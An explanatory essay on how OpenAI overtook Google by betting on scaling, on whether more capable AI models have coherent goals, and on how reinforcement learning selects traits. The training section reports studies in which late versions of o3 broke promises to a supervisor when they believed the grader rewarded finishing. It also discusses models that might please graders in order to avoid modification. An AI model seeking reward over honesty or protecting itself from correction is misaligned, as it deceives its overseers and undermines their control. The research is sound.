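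The results also varied by policy. Governments sold state-owned companies, lifted currency controls and cut top tax rates, which they could do with a few laws. Spending on pensions and health care was much harder to cut, because millions of voters depended on it. So the neoliberals got a good part of the future they pictured, far more than Lenin did, but not the small state that many of them cared about most.

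Some members thought even these gains had required too great a sacrifice. Slobodian argues in *Hayek's Bastards* (2025) that they saw environmentalism, feminism and racial justice as new threats to capitalism. According to a review in the London Review of Books, some of them responded with theories of racial hierarchy and demands for closed borders. Hayek had thought people prosper by learning to trade with strangers and overcoming tribal loyalties, but these members wanted to use those loyalties to defend the market.

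## OpenAI and Google: the bet on larger models

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, overtook much richer rivals in about five years, while Hayek's followers waited about thirty for power. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a small non-profit laboratory, and by 2023 Google was reorganising its own AI research to catch up. A common explanation is that OpenAI's leaders believed in the scaling hypothesis when Google's did not.

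### The scaling hypothesis

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers little by little so that the network gets better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The scaling hypothesis is that a fairly simple network becomes far more capable when people make it much larger and train it with much more data and computing power. If it is right, nobody has to design separate parts for grammar, logic or common sense.

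In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen explained why predicting text might be enough. A network first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words tend to appear together. The remaining mistakes are rarer and harder to fix. To predict that ice cream in a freezer will "freeze" rather than "melt", or that a dead character will stay dead, the network has to learn something about how the world works.

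Researchers measure these mistakes with a number called the loss, which falls as predictions improve. For GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, the relationship was roughly

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048).

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, measured in units of a quadrillion calculations a second for a whole day. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. Ten times as much computing would lower the loss by about 10%, and a thousand times as much by about 28%.

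The formula did not predict what a model with a lower loss would be able to do, so building one was still a gamble. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen later called it "the crucial test", because such a huge increase should have produced nothing important if the hypothesis was false. Instead, GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

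### Fifty-five people and 600 chips

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from developing AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later the company's chief executive, told Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails that came out during Musk's lawsuit against the company.

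OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in funding commitments. Musk had insisted on a large figure to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. Google had two laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. DeepMind alone spent $442 million in 2017, while OpenAI spent about $30 million.

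In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and 55 staff. The estimate comes from an email that OpenAI (2024) published in its own account of the dispute with Musk. Sutskever was asking Musk for money, so he had reason to make the gap look large. But even if he overestimated Google Brain's GPUs tenfold, Google Brain still had more than sixteen times as many as OpenAI.

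Google also led in research. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In June 2017 a team of mostly Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network used in every GPT model. It learns how the words of a passage relate to each other, and it processes them all at once, which makes it well suited to training on many chips in parallel.

In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, sent Musk a list of eight breakthroughs that other researchers particularly admired, and did not mention the transformer. Three of the breakthroughs were earlier work by people then at OpenAI, but OpenAI itself had produced none of the eight.

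### Why Google did not build GPT-3

Branwen thought Google's laboratories had the people, hardware and money to build GPT-3 first, but wrote that they "lack a vision". By his account, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on something without an obvious product. DeepMind thought it had to work out the brain's abilities one at a time and build each separately. OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind with that approach, so it had little to lose by betting on scale.

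The bet was cheap for a company of Google's size. According to *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a 2020 blog post, GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google was spending about $20 billion a year on capital projects, enough for more than 1,300 GPT-3s.

Even someone who gave scaling only a 1% chance of creating $10 billion in value should have been willing to risk $15 million on it, since 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. Google's caution looks foolish by that calculation, but managers at large companies hear many proposals with a supposed 1% chance of changing the world, and they can't easily tell which ones really have that chance.

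Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind until about 2020 and later at OpenAI, largely confirms what Branwen wrote about DeepMind. He told the podcast Manifold that the most notable thing was how little DeepMind worked on language. Its leaders believed that intelligence required experience acting in an environment, so researchers trained simulated robots and characters that moved around and interacted. Ngo was speaking long after language models had succeeded, but he still has some sympathy for DeepMind's approach and little reason to caricature it.

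His account also suggests that DeepMind had its own vision, and that its founders' strong opinions about research caused some of its difficulties. One founder, Shane Legg, had even been an early believer in computing power. Branwen remembers Legg extrapolating hardware trends in blog posts to predict the first general AI systems around 2019 and AGI by 2030.

Some researchers at Google Brain also shared the vision of larger models, but they lacked the authority to commit Google to it. In October 2019 Google published T5, a language model about seven times the size of GPT-2. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, helped build a Google chatbot and left in 2021 after the company declined to release it.

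OpenAI's emails show that its leaders came to the bet gradually. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, and that the people who might have those ideas mattered more than large clusters of computers. By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Experiments with the video game *Dota 2*, in which the AI player kept improving with more computing power, had helped change his mind.

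Even then, Sutskever and Brockman expected to reach AGI mainly through self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other, and did not plan to build large language models. Their approach was close to DeepMind's. In an update to Musk in December 2018, six months after the first GPT model, Altman still put games and robot hands ahead of language. OpenAI published these emails to prove that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, so it had little reason to select them for what they reveal about its research.

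OpenAI's forecasts were also poor. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. By July 2020 only the chatbots had arguably arrived, although AI systems have since proved such theorems and won such competitions. The founders kept their goal, put more and more faith in computing power, and changed their method when language models began to work. That flexibility probably helped them more than their forecasts did.

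### Rivals who could copy but would not

Research on business strategy helps explain why a poorer company can win this way. *The Cognitive Foundations of Visionary Strategy* (Schilling, 2017) explains that a strategy is defensible if competitors either cannot copy it or do not want to. They may not want to because they expect less from it or dislike the sacrifices it would require. Visionary leaders benefit from this unwillingness because they expect a future that others do not.

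The original owners of Starbucks sold coffee beans and did not want to run cafés. Their marketing manager, Howard Schultz, opened his own and later bought the company for $4 million. Schilling adds that firms tend to keep investing in whatever made them successful, partly because they have hired and promoted people who are good at it. DeepMind fits this description well. After succeeding with self-play in AlphaGo, it looked for more complex environments in which AI systems could play against each other.

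Rivals' unwillingness to copy a company's strategy protects the company only until the strategy visibly works. Norbert Wiener made a similar point in a passage that Branwen quotes, arguing that the one secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 and soon let outside developers use the model, so its rivals could see that the strategy worked.

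Schilling's examples are successes, so survivorship bias makes them a poor guide to how often an unpopular vision is correct. AI research has produced many firm visions that failed. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing facts and rules by hand. He worked on it for most of the next four decades, but it never led to general intelligence. The company Vicarious set out in 2010 to build human-level AI on principles taken from the brain, and raised money from Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. In 2022 Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought it for its robotics business.

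Belief in large neural networks also achieved little for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that AI had stalled for lack of computing power, and that affordable machines that could rival a human would arrive in the 2020s. His forecast has held up well, but a company that staked everything on the same idea in 1998 would almost certainly have run out of money long before it came true. OpenAI's founders had the advantage of starting when the hardware was nearly ready.

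### How long the lead lasted

Branwen expected OpenAI's competitors to be too set in their ways to catch up until it was too late, but they moved sooner. In May 2022, Branwen reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritizing scaling. How long they took to make this shift depends on what one measures.

| | OpenAI | Google | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model of at least GPT-3's size | GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, December 2021 | 18 months |
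| Chatbot open to the public | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Bard, March 2023 | 4 months |
| Model roughly as capable as GPT-4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 9 months |

(The first comparison leaves out models that use only a small part of the network for each word. Google built some very large ones before Gopher.)

These delays are short, but OpenAI gained far more from ChatGPT than four months would suggest, because it became the name people associated with AI. OpenAI did not plan this. According to Branwen, nobody inside or outside the company realised how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient website would be. He had predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models, but ChatGPT frightened them into doing so. He calls this prediction his most important mistake.

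Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory, which concentrated on Gemini, Google's answer to ChatGPT. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back to help lead the work. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. Google had enough money to buy back some of the vision it had lost, and it recovered within about three years.

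OpenAI itself had needed a rich partner before it built GPT-3. In December 2018 Musk wrote that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, its chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. OpenAI then made that change, so its later success doesn't show that his forecast was wrong. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, almost seventeen times as many as OpenAI had two years before.

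OpenAI's vision therefore brought it power largely by attracting other people's resources. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the mission "will increasingly be a superpower as AGI grows near". He added that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. Some were willing to donate, but he found a "very large appetite" for investment.

Talented people who join a company for its vision can also leave and pursue that vision elsewhere. Dario Amodei, one of the believers in scaling whom Branwen had named, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted to put more emphasis on safety, but like OpenAI they bet on larger models and soon needed rich backers. By early 2025 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic and Google about $3 billion, so Google owned part of a rival.

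In 2017 Sutskever thought that AGI might need less than $10 billion in hardware. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, and Alphabet spent about $91 billion on capital projects, though not all of it on AI.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, the AI company Musk started in 2023, is not in that group. Anthropic and OpenAI began with far fewer resources than Google, which is good evidence that a correct and unpopular belief can make up for such a disadvantage at the start. But neither could have stayed near the front without raising enormous sums, and Google's wealth let it recover from ignoring the idea for several years.

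### The future OpenAI pictured

In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of their $1 billion over the next few years.

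That expectation lasted less than two years. According to Fortune (2026), the founders had realised by 2017 that building advanced AI would take more money than a non-profit could raise. OpenAI says Musk agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company but demanded majority ownership, control and the post of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", when their goal was to prevent a dictatorship. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

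Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* gives a slightly different account, in which Musk would have appointed four of the twelve board members, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each. Musk testified that he intended his majority stake to shrink quickly as others invested.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment. Altman later told Musk that the founders had seen no alternative, given how much capital they needed. He added that the arrangement let the board cancel all the shares if safety required it.

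The non-profit's control proved weak when its board tried to use it. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the board had agreed to leave. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on profits and gave its investors ordinary shares. The non-profit kept a stake of about 26% and the right to appoint the company's board. OpenAI points out that this stake makes the non-profit one of the richest charities in the world. Critics reply that the non-profit now depends on financial returns, which the founders had said would not constrain them.

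Its promises about openness and safety also changed. Sutskever had told Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to AGI, and in 2023 the company would not disclose the size of GPT-4. That year it promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team broke up in May 2024, when its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI says it takes safety seriously and learns how to make its models safer by releasing them gradually.

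Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his early contribution at $38 million and describes his complaint that Altman and Brockman had turned to making money behind his back. His lawyers relied partly on Brockman's private diary. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* reproduces their argument that a November 2017 entry revealed secret plans. OpenAI replies that Musk had never treated it as an independent non-profit, since he had used its researchers to help fix Tesla's self-driving software earlier that year.

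In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and it did not consider whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported its finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, while his former partners said he had known about their plans all along.

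The emails support them on that point, at least for 2017. Musk had his wealth manager register a for-profit company for OpenAI that September. That was inconsistent with his defense of the non-profit, but it does not excuse OpenAI's own inconsistency. In January 2018, two months after the diary entry, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep its "moral high ground". OpenAI announced a for-profit company fourteen months later.

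OpenAI did achieve what Altman had suggested to Musk in 2015. Someone other than Google built the first widely used general AI system, and no single company controls the technology. But Brockman had also written in the same January 2018 email that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI did more than any other company to start such a race when it released ChatGPT.

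## Whether more capable AI models act more consistently

Larger models have made AI far more capable, but a capable model need not have stable goals. An AI system could have its own long-run vision only if its choices were coherent, meaning that one set of goals explained them across tasks. For years, many writers on AI risk argued that any sufficiently advanced system would be coherent, because incoherent agents waste their resources.

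### The money pump

Suppose an agent owns painting A and has $100. It prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and each time it will pay a dollar to swap a painting for one it likes better. A dealer offers it B, then C, then A. After three swaps the agent has the painting it started with and $97. After 99 swaps it still has painting A but only $1, even though every swap was an improvement by its own standards. Philosophers call this a money pump.

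An agent that noticed the problem would presumably give up one of its three preferences, while one that never noticed would lose its money to others, much as investors with false beliefs do in complete markets. On this argument, advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

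The theorem that people usually cite comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. It shows that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
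- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when the same chance of some third lottery replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent's choices between gambles then reveal its utilities. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. The agent will therefore choose it over an even chance of the best and the worst, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

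### Thornley's objection

The theorem does not involve money pumps or losses. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, reviewed the results people cite and found none proving that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility risks choosing something worse than it could have had. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they need extra assumptions that may be false.

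Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Their lack of preference is what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

A dealer might try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album, which it does not consider worse. It then swaps the album for the egg alone and has lost a dollar. But the agent can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Because it gave up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This policy never requires it to act against its preferences, because it did not prefer the egg to the album.

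The policy does not help the owner of the three paintings, because Thornley's proof assumes that preferences are not circular. The proof also assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming. But an agent with gaps in its preferences cannot be maximising expected utility, so the objection removes the guarantee that advanced AI will do so. A common reply is that "coherence theorem" was only ever a loose name for results of the form "if you avoid this kind of loss, we can describe you in that way". This reasonably defends the name but does not restore the guarantee.

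Two posts listed in AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* disagree about how much we could learn from the theorem even if AI systems met every axiom. Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can rank whole histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches and 0 to all others. Katja Grace replied that agents still face the pressure described in coherence arguments, because an agent that keeps undermining its own goals has a reason to change.

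Grace's weaker claim is more believable, but it leaves open how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that cares only about the next five minutes can satisfy all four axioms, so an agent could be perfectly coherent and still have no long-run vision.

### The hot mess theory

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that coherence falls as intelligence rises, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. Acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on behaviour, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as a system grew more complex.

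His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered smarter. Anthropic describes the participants as experts, but their rankings were still impressions. A person can do far more things than a worm, so an observer has many more chances to notice a person acting against their own goals.

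Coherence in this sense may also have little to do with power. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the theory, agrees that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but much more capable. The commenter adds that orcas would be safer living beside worms than beside humans, however well organised the worms are.

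### Sorting errors into bias and variance

In January 2026 Sohl-Dickstein and several co-authors replaced impressions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same question many times and recorded how their mistakes varied. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes ten tests. If its program fails the same test on every attempt, the model has bias, but if a different test fails each time, it has mostly variance. The researchers defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when all the mistakes are the same, to 1, when they have no consistent direction.

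The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all among the leading models of 2025. To study the effect of size, they used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. Each model usually answered each question at least 30 times.

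The clearest result is that, on every task, the models' errors were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

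Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but their errors were not always more consistent. On easy questions, errors became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, variance made up the same share of the error or a larger one, though this trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, they got closer to the right point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the networks learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily, possibly because small random errors add up over many steps unless something corrects them, as with the leaders who never adjust their course.

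Letting models reason for longer made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers had a larger effect. For each science question, o4-mini gave 320 answers, which were averaged in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. But averaging isn't possible for actions an AI agent can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

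Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If that is right, powerful AI systems may do serious damage without any long-run vision.

### A better model with a worse score

Measuring variance as a share of the error can produce odd results. Take two models with these errors:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
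|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Total error | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 67% |
| Total error after averaging ten answers | 0.093 | 0.012 |

Model 2's average answer is a third as far from the target as Model 1's, its answers scatter less, and its total error is a quarter as large. It still scores as far more incoherent because its bias has shrunk more than its variance.

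The last row shows that averaging ten answers removes 60% of Model 2's error but less than a quarter of Model 1's. A high score therefore means that averaging repeated answers will remove a large share of a model's error, but it does not mean that the model is erratic.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection with an extreme example. A model with a variance of 0.001 and far less bias would score as more than 99% incoherent, although it would almost never be wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent. The critique also disputes the reported effect of size, because consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. In larger Gemma 3 models from Google, for example, errors were more consistent in four of five groups of questions and slightly less consistent in the hardest group.

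The critique raises the deeper problem that bias in these experiments mixes inability with wrong aims. The smallest networks in the imitation task consistently missed the target because they could not reach it, and nobody would say they were pursuing a different goal. Conversely, a model hiding a goal of its own might answer every test question correctly and show no bias.

A reply from the paper's team accepted some of this. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the quantity and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The revised paper also acknowledges that bias could dominate if developers train models on badly specified goals, which the chosen tasks mostly avoided.

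These objections weaken the finding about long reasoning less than the one about size, because the comparison within each question holds accuracy roughly constant. But the finding about long reasoning concerns how models miss targets that the researchers set. To test whether a model has stable goals of its own, researchers have to compare its choices across many questions.

### Consistent preferences in larger models

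Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, made that comparison in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described 500 possible outcomes, asked language models to choose between pairs of them, and looked for a single utility scale that would explain the choices.

The scale allows for some inconsistency by treating each utility as a bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the difference between them has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time. If its preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of utilities would predict its choices well.

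The preferences of more capable models fitted such a scale better. Circular preferences became rarer, making up less than 1% of cases in the largest models. More capable models also came closer to ranking gambles by the average utility of the possible outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. Both findings support the old argument for coherence and count against the hot mess theory.

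Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries several times as highly as lives in others. The original study had made the model pick one side. When Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let it answer that the two were equal, it mostly did (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025). They also found that small changes in how a question is presented can change models' apparent preferences.

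Other critics questioned how the study handled the order of options. It presented each pair in both orders and counted a model as indifferent if it picked the first option both times, but a model may do that without comparing the outcomes at all. A larger model may also be more consistent simply because it has learned more exactly what people tend to say about money, health or death, which would not give it any aim of its own.

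The study bears more directly on long-run planning because it measured how GPT-4o discounts future money. The results fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. If a sum due in t years is worth 1/(1 + t) of the same sum today, an agent values $110 in eleven years at 110/12, or $9.17, and $100 in ten years at 100/11, or $9.09, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. Ten years later, it can have $100 at once or $110 in a year. It now values the $110 at only $55, so it takes the $100.

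Such an agent can rank every outcome consistently on any given day and still abandon its plans. The patient households in the economic models never abandon theirs, because they discount by the same factor every year. A vision requires consistency over time as well as between options, and *Utility Engineering* provides much better evidence that AI models are consistent between options than that they are consistent over time.

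### How training selects traits

If AI systems acquire stable goals, those goals will probably come from training. Developers first train a model to imitate text, including examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Reinforcement learning therefore selects among behaviours, and its mathematics is similar to that of Crawford's model of competing values.

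The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this similarity to predict how a model's behaviour will change. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share π of attempts, and that those attempts score g standard deviations above the rest. They are then (1 − π)g above the overall average, while the other attempts are πg below it. Training pushes each kind of attempt in proportion to how common it is and how far it lies from the average. The behaviour therefore gains in proportion to π(1 − π)g, and the alternatives lose the same amount. With L for the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π/(1 − π)), and κη for a constant that reflects how fast the model learns,

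dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π).

The Beam researchers estimated the constant from a single training run and used the equation to predict gains in other behaviours. Its predictions were more accurate than those based only on how common each behaviour had been before reinforcement learning.

The factor π(1 − π) greatly slows the spread of behaviours that start out rare, because a grader can reward a behaviour only when the model tries it. In Crawford's equation, the log-odds rise at a constant rate, so a group that begins at 0.1% takes only one and a half times as long to reach half the population as one that begins at 1%. In the Beam equation it takes more than nine times as long, if g stays the same. A trait's starting frequency therefore matters far more in AI training than in Crawford's model or in the markets that Blume and Easley studied.

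Traits can also spread without earning any reward themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates this spread with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a small model where the researchers could calculate every probability exactly, the change in a trait at each step equalled its covariance with selection.

Suppose that half of a model's answers sound confident, and that 60% of the confident answers are correct but only 40% of the others. A training step makes correct answers 20% more common and incorrect ones 20% less common. The share of confident answers becomes

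0.5 × (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.52.

Confidence rose by two percentage points, although the grader rewarded only correctness. A goal could spread the same way if it happened to occur alongside good answers.

### Long-run goals or the pursuit of reward?

Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards and providing it, goes with high scores on almost every task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explain why varied training should favour this trait. If a model trains for 1,000 rounds on one kind of task, a habit that suits the task gets 1,000 rounds of reinforcement, as much as reward-seeking does. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit gets only ten, while reward-seeking can still gain from all 1,000. With enough variety, reward-seeking wins out in the toy model even if it is very rare at the start.

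Teun van der Weij and colleagues made a similar prediction in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separately measures each pressure that makes a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested the framework itself on several models and training methods.

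An experiment on OpenAI's o3 suggests that this kind of selection happens in practice. A model that pursues its grader's approval normally behaves just like one that pursues its developers' intentions, because graders mostly reward what developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two motives by training two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents to change its beliefs. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished.

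They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. They repeated this with versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
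| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what seemed likely to earn it a high score. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences in programming style more than earlier versions did, while their responses to other authorities changed relatively little.

OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the effect may depend on how a company trains its models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

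Developers can also select for traits they want. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on a broad range of other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model from OpenAI with only 100 training steps, but got much weaker results on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

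A model that seeks reward is coherent in one respect, since a single aim explains its behavior on very different tasks. But it doesn't need a vision of the future or a plan that extends beyond its next score. If the grader starts rewarding something different, the model's behavior changes too. Most of the evidence from training therefore concerns an aim that is general but short-term.

It would be worrying if some models sought reward as a means to something else, which Højmark and colleagues call instrumental reward-seeking. A model might please its grader to avoid modification or to gain influence later, which would require a goal that lasts beyond the task and a plan for protecting it. Their experiment cannot distinguish such a model from one that wants approval for its own sake, because both do what they think the grader rewards. The two would behave differently only once graders could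 no longer affect anything the instrumental model cared about, because it would then have no reason to keep pleasing them.

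## AI agents in strategy games and simulated companies

Researchers have begun giving AI agents a single goal to pursue on their own through a long game or a simulated year of business. The results are relevant to a 2022 argument about whether an AI that planned far ahead would have much advantage over people who use AI tools.

### Why long-range planning might not pay

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They do not expect the same in running a company or a country, because the results of a leader's decisions depend on what many other people do over many years, which nobody can predict well.

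In a system like this, greater skill at forecasting lets someone see only a little further ahead. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every month. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so a forecaster who starts with information a thousand times as precise as everyone else's can see only about ten months further. Past some horizon, even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb.

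Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A plan to raise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until it has played out. They think an AI with long-term goals would face people equipped with powerful short-term AI, which is not the contest that people worried about an AI takeover usually picture. Their example is a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI. The second firm would need a large advantage in strategy, and they see little evidence that it would have one.

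They support this with scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

They also expect long-range strategy to be hard to train. If any single step can ruin an attempt, an AI that receives a reward only after many steps learns little. With a 1% chance of ruin at each step, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000 steps.

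### The replies

The Swedish figures are weak evidence. The tests measured one kind of ability, and leaders also need experience and other talents. Chief executives' scores also rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, which suggests that ability matters to the people who choose them.

A more serious objection is that the weather always returns to its normal range, while the wealth and technology of companies and countries have kept growing for centuries. An actor can therefore plan to gather money, computing power and allies without knowing which of them it will need. It also needs forecasts less if it keeps adjusting its plans.

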